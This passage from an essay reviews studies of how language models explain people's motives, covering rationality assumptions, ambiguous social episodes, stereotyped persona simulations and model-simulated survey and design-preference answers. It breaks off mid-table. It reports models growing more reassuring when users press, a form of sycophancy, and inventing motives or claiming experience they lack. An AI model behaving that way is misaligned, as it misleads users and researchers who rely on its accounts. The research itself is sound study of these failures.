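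P(j) = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(Uₙ))

where Uⱼ is the total value of the sweets in that option. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the values given the choice:

P(values | choice) = P(choice | values) × P(values) / P(choice)

For example, suppose the other sweets are worth 1 each. Under the formula, the person will take X over two other sweets 88% of the time if X is worth 4, but 27% of the time if X is worth 1. The choice is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if X is worth 4. If the alternative is only one other sweet, the probabilities are 95% and 50%, so the choice is only 1.9 times as likely and the observer learns less from it.

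When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. In another version of the task, with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. People followed the rational models less closely in that version, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to theirs than to any rational model's (the highest correlation was 0.74). So GPT-4o resembled people watching someone choose more than the people choosing.

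Expecting people to choose sensibly could easily lead an observer to invent motives. In the pizza example, the observer will look for something attractive in the chosen answer, such as its brevity, and is less likely to consider that the person tapped it because it was at the top.

The study doesn't show that models overestimate greed. Money was the only thing at stake in the gambles, so a model that treats people as good at calculating would make the same predictions as one that treats them as caring only about money. Researchers could separate the two with Heath's ranking task, by having a model predict how customer service staff rank pay and learning and comparing its predictions with the staff's own rankings. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the gambling choices, so their study can't show whether models predict them more or less accurately than an ordinary person does.

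### Have newer models changed?

Liu and colleagues published the first version of their paper in June 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Later studies have found less uniform results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, the age, gender, education and income of real participants. Both models predicted that the participants would be more risk-averse than they actually were, although o1-mini was closer. This error differs from assuming that people maximise expected value, since someone who dislikes risk will often turn down the gamble with the higher average payoff.

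Other recent work looks at what models choose when they answer for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a simple formula with four adjustable numbers predicted the choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, but predicted people's choices less well. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but that advanced large models often give the rational answer to questions about beliefs.

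In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, a model's own choices were similar to what it expected of people, though the two don't have to match. If that is still true, newer models may be better at imitating human preferences while still expecting people to form their beliefs too rationally, but this is speculative.

### Explaining events that have no known motive

People often ask chatbots to explain someone's behaviour when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions of this kind for *What Did They Mean?* and collected 72 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. One question was about a woman who laughed at everything during an evening out, then said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini said there was a strong possibility that she was interested. In another, a student worried that a teacher didn't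 think highly of them, and Claude answered that the student was probably reading too much into it.

Only 9 of the 72 answers met a strict standard for keeping the uncertainty open. An answer failed if its advice assumed one interpretation, or if it favoured one while using words like "maybe". Only 29 answers settled on a single account of what had happened. One author coded the answers, and the paper doesn't report agreement with a second coder.

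*Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 604 short episodes. In one, the narrator shares some news and Sarah says "You should be proud of that achievement" in a flat voice, then turns back to her drink. Two models wrote candidate episodes, and a third selected those that could be read as either friendly or unfriendly. Sarah is fictional and there is no more information about her in the episode, so no explanation of her behaviour can be correct, but the researchers could still measure which explanations models preferred.

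They gave the episodes to eight models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They first asked each model to list as many plausible explanations as it could. Another model labelled the explanations, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample of answers.

About 30% of the listed explanations were negative, involving things like distress, hostility or difficult circumstances, and about 18% were positive. But judged only by what they implied about the narrator, 18% were positive and 10% negative. The models suggested more often that Sarah was having a hard time than that she disliked the narrator. The labelling rules make this contrast look larger than it might otherwise, because an explanation with both good and bad elements counted as negative overall, while a reassuring explanation unrelated to the narrator counted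 as positive towards the narrator.

In other versions, the narrator began by describing symptoms of depression or social anxiety. These symptoms give no information about why Sarah spoke flatly, but mentioning them changed the motives that models attributed to her. When the narrator described symptoms of depression, 39% of explanations were negative, compared with 30% when the narrator disclosed no symptoms. Both disclosures also made explanations slightly more favourable to the narrator.

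### Do models commit when the user presses them?

Fong and colleagues then had the narrator ask again three times, without adding any information about the event. The narrator first said they kept replaying the interaction and asked how the model would explain it. Next they said they still felt unsettled, and finally that they needed a clear answer before they could stop thinking about it. The table shows how strongly models endorsed their explanations when the narrator disclosed no symptoms.

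| Strength of the explanation | List of explanations | "I keep replaying this" | "I still feel unsettled" | "I need a clear answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only possible | 93.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |
| Likely or preferred | 1.6% | 44.6% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Highly certain | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The biggest change came when the question asked for the model's opinion instead of a list. A list can be expected to contain mostly possibilities, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of pressure.

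The pattern is less clear among the three requests for an opinion. The share of highly certain explanations rose from 1.9% to 4.9%, but the share that models merely preferred fell by about ten percentage points. Most of the rise in certainty came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which went from 6.5% to 18.3%, and Nemotron-3-Super, which went from 3.2% to 14.4%. None of the other six models ended above 2.2%.

Fong and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which some models received the final request at the start of the conversation. Answers to the same request were more certain and more favourable to the narrator after the longer conversation. Repeated questioning therefore seems to have some effect, but these results don't support a general claim that models' answers become confident when users push them.

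The content of the explanations changed more than their certainty. By the final request, 37% were positive towards the narrator and under 7% were negative. The researchers combine content and certainty in a single score:

score = (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ) / n

Here v is 1 if the explanation is positive towards the narrator, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is neutral. The weight c is 1/3 if the explanation is possible, 2/3 if likely and 1 if highly certain. If a model answers that Sarah was probably proud of the narrator, might have been jealous and might have been tired, the score is (2/3 − 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about 11%.

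Without any disclosure, the average score rose from 3.8% for the lists to 17.7% for the final answers. Most of the increase came before the narrator repeated the question, since the score was already 16.4% at the first request for an opinion. For narrators with social anxiety, the score continued to rise, from 20.0% to 23.4%.

The two ambiguity studies measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about how cautious models are. Yuan and colleagues count a hedged answer as a failure if it still favours one interpretation, whereas Fong and colleagues record how strongly each explanation is worded. An answer such as "she was probably just tired" would fail the first test without counting as highly certain in the second. Both results matter to someone asking about a friend, who may remember the explanation but forget that it was hedged.

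### Why models might invent motives

Models learn from text in which people often explain other people's behavior. If those explanations exaggerate self-interest, a model could learn the exaggeration. People's accounts of their own motives may not correct it. In *The norm of self-interest*, Miller (2001) argues that people in Western cultures speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do, because they think others expect self-interest.

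Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes a possible example. Charities often raise more when they offer donors something in return, such as candles, even if the donors would never buy it in a shop. On this view, the exchange lets people be generous without saying so. A donor who writes that they wanted some candles leaves a misleading record of why they gave, and a model trained on many such records could underestimate generosity.

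Liu and colleagues suggest that training text could also mislead because editing removes mistakes and bad logic from books and articles, which may make people seem more rational than they are. Both ideas are conjectures as explanations of what models do.

The closest experiment is *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), which trained language models on artificial calculations and varied the numbers in them. The models' internal representations predicted human choices best when particular probabilities and amounts appeared in the calculations about as often as they do in real life. This shows that training data can affect how well a model captures people's choices, but it doesn't test the reasons a model gives for those choices. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without self-interested explanations, then compare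 the motives they attribute to people.

The evidence that prompts matter is stronger. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93 on the same gambles, so instructions can change how rational a model expects people to be. In the study by Fong and colleagues, asking for an opinion instead of a list cut the share of purely tentative explanations from 94% to 54%. That comparison isolates the effect of the prompt less well, because the narrator also expressed distress and the model had already produced its list.

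Neither ambiguity study offered models an explicit way to decline. Yuan and colleagues' instructions described the situations as ambiguous, but most answers still favoured an interpretation, so mentioning ambiguity may not be enough to get models to decline. Researchers could test whether an explicit option helps by telling models in half the conversations that they may say the evidence is insufficient. They would also need some cases with good evidence, because a model that always declined would be useless.

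Training on human preferences could also encourage invented motives. If people rate a tidy explanation above an admission that nobody can tell, a model trained on those ratings will produce more tidy explanations.

Fong and colleagues suggest that models may treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction and become more reassuring or decisive. This would be a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Yuan and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. In their study, models developed the narrator's own interpretation in 36% of first-person answers and 19% of third-person ones, which fits sycophancy, although the difference is small enough to be chance. But models also replaced the narrator's interpretation with a different one in 9 of the 72 answers, which sycophancy doesn't easily explain.

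None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much the training contributes. That comparison would be especially informative for cases like Sarah's, where there is no correct motive to find, so better evidence couldn't explain an increase in the model's confidence.

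## When does a model's portrait of a group become a caricature?

Some folk theories of motives are about a particular group, such as the idea that yoga teachers choose pizza because they avoid meat. Such a theory can reflect a real difference and still be wrong about most of the group. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Irish, whom people picture with red hair although only about 10% have it. People also think of Floridians as elderly, but only about 17% are 65 or older, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. Red hair and old age come to mind because they are more common in these groups than elsewhere.

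### How a true difference can mislead

In the model that Bordalo and colleagues propose, the trait that people most readily associate with a group is the one with the highest value of this ratio:

P(trait | group) / P(trait | others)

The top of the ratio is the share of the group that has the trait, and the bottom is the share of the comparison group that has it. Suppose that everyone who chooses pizza has one main reason:

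| Main reason | Yoga teachers | Other people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the taste | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Avoids meat | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Anything else | 30% | 35% | 0.86 |

Avoiding meat has the highest ratio, so it comes to mind first, even though taste is six times as common. Explaining yoga teachers' choices by their diet correctly identifies a difference between the groups but gives the wrong reason for 90% of the teachers.

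How badly this distorts someone's beliefs depends on how much weight they give the ratio. In one version of the model, people multiply each true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

believed share = P(trait | group) × ratio^θ / (sum of the same product over all traits)

If θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. If it is 1, someone will think that 19% of yoga teachers choose pizza to avoid meat and 57% for the taste. The rarer reason overtakes the common one only when θ is above about 2.6. At 3, they will think that 50% choose it to avoid meat and 38% for the taste.

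People probably don't usually reduce a group to its most distinctive traits. When Bordalo and colleagues fitted a related version of the model to beliefs about American liberals and conservatives, it worked best on the assumption that people forget only the least distinctive positions. But an account of someone's choice often has room for only one reason, and if the writer picks the most distinctive one, the common reason is left out.

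The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but might seem Catholic compared with the Scots. To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, beside cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same two colours, 35% of participants wrongly said that more of the girls wore green. When the boys wore blue instead of green, this rose to 46%, although the girls' shirts hadn't changed. Across several similar experiments with 741 people, the average effect was about nine percentage points.

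Real political beliefs show the same exaggeration. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative. The model expresses this as

believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

where γ is 0 if people are accurate and rises as they exaggerate.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* to compare six language models with American survey respondents. The models and respondents had placed the Democratic and Republican parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. The average γ was 0.44 for the respondents and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. If Republicans really averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.44 would put Republicans at 5.9, and GPT-4's γ of 0.89 would put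 them at 6.8.

These averages hide a lot of variation, and the models are now old. The survey questions were also about where each party stands, while the true averages came from voters' descriptions of their own views. Politicians may be more extreme than their voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be an accurate description of the party.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the first method for measuring caricature in text that models write in place of people. It defines a *caricature* as a portrayal that sets a group apart from others (individuation) and exaggerates those differences.

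The method's name comes from four things that define a simulation. The *context* is the imagined setting, such as an online forum, and the *model* is the program that writes the text. The *persona* is whoever the model speaks as, and the *topic* is what it speaks about. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments by 15 personas on 30 pairs of topics, each with one general and one specific topic. They also had it answer 30 survey questions as if in an interview. They collected 100 texts for every combination.

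To score a nonbinary person's comments on reading guitar music, they first collected two sets of default comments. One came from "a person" writing about guitar music, and the other from a nonbinary person with no set topic. They then took two measurements:

1. **Individuation.** They converted the comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings. A classifier learned from 80% of the comments to tell the nonbinary person's from those of "a person", and they tested it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, 50%, the comments can't be a caricature.
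2. **Exaggeration.** They found the words that best distinguish the two default sets, and used the embeddings of those words to draw an axis from the topic to the persona. They then measured how closely each set of comments lines up with the persona end.

The second measurement gives the score:

exaggeration = (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

Here c is the average alignment of the comments being tested, c₁ is the average for "a person" on the same topic, and c₂ is the average for the persona with no topic. If c₁ is −0.2, c₂ is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the comments are as much about guitar music as those of "a person", and a score of 1 means they are no more about it than comments the persona makes with no topic.

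In GPT-4's 2023 texts, the classifier distinguished every persona from "a person" at a rate above chance, though it was least accurate for men and women in the forum comments. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores on the forum. In the interviews, the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, especially health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. Narrower questions about health produced less caricature than the single word "health".

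The comments include reasons for the personas' preferences. One simulated nonbinary guitarist finds reading music empowering because it lets them express themselves beyond the limits of gender, while a simulated man likes his guide because the steps are easy to follow. When asked about cars, a nonbinary persona wants a gender-neutral design, and a man praises his Honda's fuel efficiency. GPT-4 was given only the label, so the wish for a gender-neutral design is an invented motive.

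The method's biggest weakness is that it uses no human writing. It compares GPT-4's texts with other texts by GPT-4, so it can't measure how often real nonbinary guitarists mention gender. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. The simulated women scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it wrote a comment in which one of them was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a later study of five models, found a similar pattern for gender. Nonbinary personas described themselves in less varied ways than others and used more words that marked them out as a group, while male personas were among the most varied. Among racial groups, simulated Black people gave survey opinions closest to those of their real counterparts, and simulated White people gave the least accurate ones. The Black persona was among the most exaggerated in Cheng and colleagues'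 forum test, so a model may caricature how a group talks without being especially wrong about its opinions. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Members and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models with people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some of the 3,200 participants in the US answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered from the perspective of each identity, and the researchers tested which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

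The main version of the test converts every answer into an embedding. For each model answer, it measures the distance to the nearest answer by a real member of the group and to the nearest imitation by an outsider. If the imitation is usually nearer, the model portrays the group as outsiders imagine it. Five other versions use different measures of similarity, because there is no single right way to compare free text.

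The table shows how many comparisons put the models significantly closer to the outsiders. Each comparison is one model, one question and one measure.

| Identity | "What is it like to be…?" (24 comparisons) | Political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, this also happened in just over half the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. It didn't happen when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively, tasks in which identity made little difference to the answers. Because the six measures all use the same answers, 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 independent tests would be.

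In one answer, GPT-4 writes as a person with impaired vision who may view immigration differently because they can't fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well start from what they would be unable to see, but people who live with impaired vision, like everyone else, have other reasons for their views on immigration.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write online, so much of the text that mentions a group by name is about its members rather than by them. That would explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race. It also fits another of their experiments, where they replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants. Names helped less for White men and women.

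All four models also made each group too uniform, giving less varied answers than its real members on nearly every measure. For example, the models often wrote about nonbinary people's frustration when others ignore their pronouns, but one nonbinary participant reported using both "he" and "they". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only about three of five answer categories across 100 responses. When the researchers raised GPT-4's *temperature*, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

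They attribute the uniformity to how models learn, which they say rewards the most likely answer, and they expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem. This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose that 60% of a group would give one answer and 40% another, and a model gives the first answer with probability q. The standard training objective, cross-entropy, penalises it by

loss = −0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

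The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when the model gives the popular answer 90% of the time (q = 0.9). So this objective rewards a model for reproducing the group's disagreements, at least if it learns perfectly.

Later training towards answers that people prefer may remove more variety, and the researchers suspect that it made the GPT models especially uniform. But it is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a model trained on examples without moralising answers was also less varied than people. All four models date from 2023, so newer ones need to be tested for the same problem.

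Designers face similar problems when they write personas to represent a product's users. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten personas written by AI with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. Participants found the AI's more informative, consistent and clear, but also more positive and stereotypical, which made them seem unrealistic and generic. The personas were not checked against actual users, so the ratings measure only how plausible they seemed. A design team that chose on clarity alone would have picked the more stereotypical set.

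### How can a model be too uniform and too stereotyped?

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers often don't change much with the profile they receive, although one would expect them to if models exaggerate the differences between groups. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3 the demographic profiles of 100 real people from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and had the models predict those people's answers to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. When the models answered directly, they got 31–41% exactly right, which Yu and colleagues describe as slightly better than chance.

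To encourage more variety, the researchers had the models first write several opinions for each feature of a person's profile, such as their sex or education. On half the questions, these opinions all supported the same view, whatever the feature. For example, the models always favoured letting governments use video surveillance in public places.

The models did mention the profiles in their reasons. One question was whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay, and the models agreed that it is, whatever the profile. For a Protestant woman with little education, a model strongly agreed and wrote in her voice that, as such a person, she found deep fulfilment in managing her home. The woman had in fact agreed, so the prediction was close. But the model would probably have agreed on behalf of someone quite different, and her religion and education mainly made a stock opinion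 sound personal.

Another profile described a man born in the 1970s who had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Answering for him, the model strongly disagreed and made up the explanation that he valued education equally for both sexes despite the norms he had grown up with.

Yu and colleagues blame training on human preferences for the models' fixed views. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training.

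Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree even more directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models people's demographic details and asked them to answer questions from two large surveys. The models' answers depended far too much on demographics, and larger models were no better. In the US, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

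Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found in *Necessary for What?* that models make groups look too similar. They tested 14 models on American surveys, giving them eight of each respondent's earlier answers, with or without a demographic profile. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin.

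Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues look at the share of variation that group membership explains:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

A model can raise this share without increasing the difference between groups, just by making each group more uniform. In this invented example, two groups of equal size rate their confidence in banks:

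| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average in group A | 3 | 3.25 |
| Average in group B | 4 | 3.75 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 2 | 0.25 |
| Share of variation explained by group | 6% | 50% |

The model has halved the difference between the groups, but it has reduced the variation within each group even more, so a person's group now predicts their answer much better.

This can't fully reconcile the studies, because Chen and colleagues also found that models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Their models received only demographics, while Wang, Shan and Ku's also saw earlier answers, which may have made them rely less on the label. Wang, Shan and Ku measured errors on real differences of at least five percentage points, whereas Chen and colleagues included questions where the real difference was tiny. Models might inflate small differences and shrink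 large ones, which would fit both results, but neither study tests this directly.

Even when models show a realistic difference between groups, it may come mostly from the group label in the prompt. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by shuffling the profiles, so that a model might see a Catholic's earlier answers with an atheist's profile. They found more differences between groups when they sorted the model's new answers by the group named in the prompt than when they sorted them by the respondent's real group. A model that reproduces a known gap between Catholics and atheists may therefore be answering as a typical Catholic or atheist and making little use of the person's earlier answers. Earlier research they cite found that people's previous answers or interviews predict their views better than demographics do.

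These errors affect decisions. When Chen and colleagues had the models identify which group a product team should target, the models chose the wrong one in 50–72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the international survey, the models showed a difference between groups where real people showed none. If the team then asked a model why one group was keener, it would be asking for the motive behind a difference that didn't exist.

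### The same decision with different reasons

In the housewife example, the demographic details affected the reason more than the answer. A cleaner way to study this effect on reasons is to fix the outcome, change only the person's group, and compare the reasons. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) did this for decisions about people rather than for their preferences. Five models explained why, for example, an employer had rejected an applicant or a bank had refused a loan. Each of the 80 scenarios had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, which a name often signalled.

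Veldanda reports significant differences between the explanations on all eight measures, including length, tone and hedging. This means less than it seems, because the study tested only whether the size of the difference was above zero, and any two explanations with different wording will differ somewhat. It has no control in which both names come from the same group, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from demographics.

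Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, and explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men. Differences by race and age weren't statistically significant. The religious comparison uses only eight scenarios. Veldanda made 25 comparisons of this kind and found four significant differences, while chance alone would produce about one. At least one of the four differences is probably real, but it isn't clear which. In the two models that Veldanda tested further, telling them to ignore personal characteristics didn't significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or hedging.

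The same design would work for preferences if it included the missing control. Researchers could tell a model that someone chose "Pizza!" over "Go eat steak", vary the person's name across groups, and count how often the model's account mentions avoiding meat. As the control, they could swap names within a group to measure how much the accounts vary anyway. If the accounts mentioned avoiding meat more often for one group than that variation could explain, the motive would have come from the name.

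## Do model-written reasons match the reasons people give?

Swapping the name in a prompt can show that a motive came from the name, but not what reason the real person would have given. To learn that, researchers need people's own answers to "why" questions, which few studies of simulated people use. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that simulate people with language models. Only 11 included any free text, and only 4 relied mainly on it. Multiple-choice answers are easier to score, but they can't record a reason the researchers didn't think of.

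Ma and colleagues want simulations to use more open-ended questions, partly because a model's explanation might show whether it has captured the person it simulates. They imagine a simulated conservative who doubts climate change and cites economic priorities and shifting scientific claims. But a model relying only on a stereotype of conservatives would write the same coherent explanation, so the check measures plausibility rather than fidelity to the person. Ma and colleagues warn about this, and add that few surveys contain free-text answers to compare with a model's.

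Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, set a stricter standard for using models to try out open-ended survey questions. Under that standard, the models' answers should closely resemble people's, and each kind of answer should be about as common as it is among people.

### Choosing between designs

The most direct comparison comes from product design. Companies often show people several versions of a screen, ask which they prefer, and then ask follow-up questions such as "Why did you choose this design?" Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, obtained 29 of these tests from different organisations that use the research platform UXtweak. The tests had 2,073 participants, 78 choice tasks and 190 follow-up questions, 147 of them open-ended.

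The researchers gave the same images and questions to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. In the main version, each model received a description of the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personality types, and wrote answers for 20 imaginary participants at a time.

GPT-4.1's most popular design was also the real participants' favourite in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2 picked the favourite in 65%, though the researchers found no significant improvement over GPT-4.1 in how well it matched people's choices. Guessing would have been right less than half the time, because some tasks had more than two options.

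The simulated votes were also too evenly spread. Kuric and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here k is the number of designs and p₁ is the share of votes for the first one. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same design and 1 if the votes split equally. H averaged 0.86 for people and 0.93 for GPT-4.1. With two designs, those averages would correspond to splits of about 72–28 and 65–35, so a design team that asked the model might conclude the choice mattered less than it did.

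The results were worse when the model answered as one person at a time. Nearly all the imaginary participants chose the same design, and H fell to 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 95–5. Removing the details about the audience made no significant difference, which suggests the model made little use of them.

To compare the open-ended answers, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for people and for the model, and measured how closely the two averages, a and b, point in the same direction:

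similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Model-written and human reasons had a similarity of about 0.25 when compared by wording and about 0.70 when compared by meaning. Even a bad explanation would score fairly high on meaning, because everyone was answering the same question about the same designs. Answers from different versions of the simulation had a similarity to one another of about 0.4 in wording and 0.9 in meaning. Comparing the answers of one half of the human participants with those of the other half would give a more useful benchmark.

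The 43 closed follow-up questions, which offered a list of answers, are easier to interpret. The distribution of the model's answers differed significantly from people's on 53% of them. The other 47% may not all be good matches, because the tests averaged only about 71 participants each, too few to detect small differences.

### Praise for buttons that were all the same

Kuric and colleagues also read the open-ended answers. People often mentioned a specific difference between the designs, such as whether an element was on the left or the right. The models often gave reasons that would suit almost any design, such as its clarity or "vibe". They sometimes paired a general compliment with a general complaint that had no clear connection to it, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend".

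At other times the models focused on one element. In one case, a model praised how visible the buttons were, although every option had the same buttons. A feature that all the options share can't be a good explanation for choosing one of them, so researchers can identify this motive as invented without asking anyone.

The model-written reasons also included experience the models couldn't have had, such as knowing a design "from other websites", without naming any. None expressed dislike of all the options or a personal aversion, whereas some people objected to sharing information that a design showed. People also complained about unfamiliar wording that the models accepted. Kuric and colleagues attribute some of this to training that makes models helpful and agreeable, but they didn't test that explanation.

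The model's reasons differed from people's even when it picked the same favourite, so a team that checked only the votes would not notice that the explanations were wrong.

When the models wrote for a whole audience, their answers did vary in meaning about as much as people's. But Kuric and colleagues point out that irrelevant and nonsensical answers also increase variety, so varied reasons aren't necessarily realistic.

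All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells a platform for testing designs on people and could lose business if companies used models instead. They declare no competing interests. The tests belong to UXtweak's customers and are private, so outsiders can't reread the answers or check how common each pattern was. Only 36% of tasks had a follow-up question that explicitly asked why. Other follow-ups asked, for example, what the chosen design made the participant think, which may bring out impressions rather than reasons. Newer models than GPT-5.2 now exist and might do better, although GPT-5.2 was no closer to people than GPT-4.1 on the closed questions and was significantly worse at ranking the answers by popularity.

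### Reasons taken from the advertisement

A smaller study suggests where some of the generic praise may come from. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, had 94 Indian women read descriptions of three imaginary sunscreens, rate how likely they were to buy each one and explain why. The sunscreens were an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299.

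A language model sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence, and a larger model checked the difficult cases. Each kind of reason was scored +1 if it favoured buying the sunscreen, −1 if it weighed against buying it and 0 if the woman didn't mention it. Pandey and Jajoo then trained a simple statistical model to predict the women's 1-to-5 ratings. Its average error was 0.86 points using only information about the woman and the product, and 0.63 when her reasons were added. The lower error shows that the women's reasons fitted their ratings, but not that the reasons caused them, because the women gave their ratings before explaining them.

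For 30 difficult cases, the researchers had a model from the GPT-5 family predict the reasons from the woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product description. They put these predictions into the same statistical model in place of the real reasons:

| Reasons used | Average error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Other women's, at random | 1.85 |
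| Written by the model | 2.28 |

The model identified 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed matched theirs. It therefore seems to have listed about three times as many reasons as they did.

Pandey and Jajoo found that models often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that the plant-based ingredients in an Ayurvedic sunscreen could protect her skin. A model given the sunscreen's description may list those same ingredients as a reason to buy it. Both accounts mention plants, so a measure of similar meaning could easily miss that one is a reason against buying and the other a reason for it.

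The researchers work for a company, Kairosity, and the study covers one product category. The 30 cases were difficult, so the model may do better on ordinary ones. Related models sorted the women's answers and predicted them, so mistakes in the sorting could affect the comparison.

### Answers that people may have pasted from a chatbot

Sometimes a model writes the answers without the researchers' knowledge. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey in 2025 about data collected by drones, and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected someone of using a language model if any of these applied:

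- The person copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere.
- They pasted text at least once for every open-ended question.
- The pasted text included words from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT".
- They said at the end of the survey that they had used AI.

This identified 46 of 199 participants. One question asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the other participants, and were 31 words long instead of 12. Yet only 11.1% of them included a request to delete the data, compared with 29.6% of the others. So the suspected answers covered more concerns, but more often left out one that mattered to many people.

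A question about whom participants would like to have dinner with produced a similar contrast. Sixteen of the 46 suspected answers named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Some added an unrequested reason, such as wanting to learn about Leonardo da Vinci's creativity. The other participants most often chose someone from their own lives, such as a relative who had died.

Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model. Someone might have written their own answer and had a chatbot tidy it up, or composed it in another program. Judging from the figures, about 41 of the 46 suspected participants also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Some of the contrast between the groups may therefore reflect differences between the platforms' workers. The question about drones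 also asked what people wanted rather than why, so the answers are only indirect evidence about reasons.

Xu and Malkin's study casts doubt on the human answers that models are compared with. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 84% of participants from Mechanical Turk of submitting chatbot answers, but only 8% of those from Prolific. If many of the "human" reasons a researcher collects come from chatbots, models will look more like people than they are.

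### Reasons for political views

Many studies simulate political opinions, but most compare the opinions rather than the reasons. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight small, freely downloadable models with 843 Americans who had answered questions about affordable housing. People supported a project less when it was an eighth of a mile from their home than when it was two miles away, and support fell more among homeowners than among renters. The table shows how much more it fell among homeowners, on a four-point scale, for people and for the model that came closest to them.

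| Group | People | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
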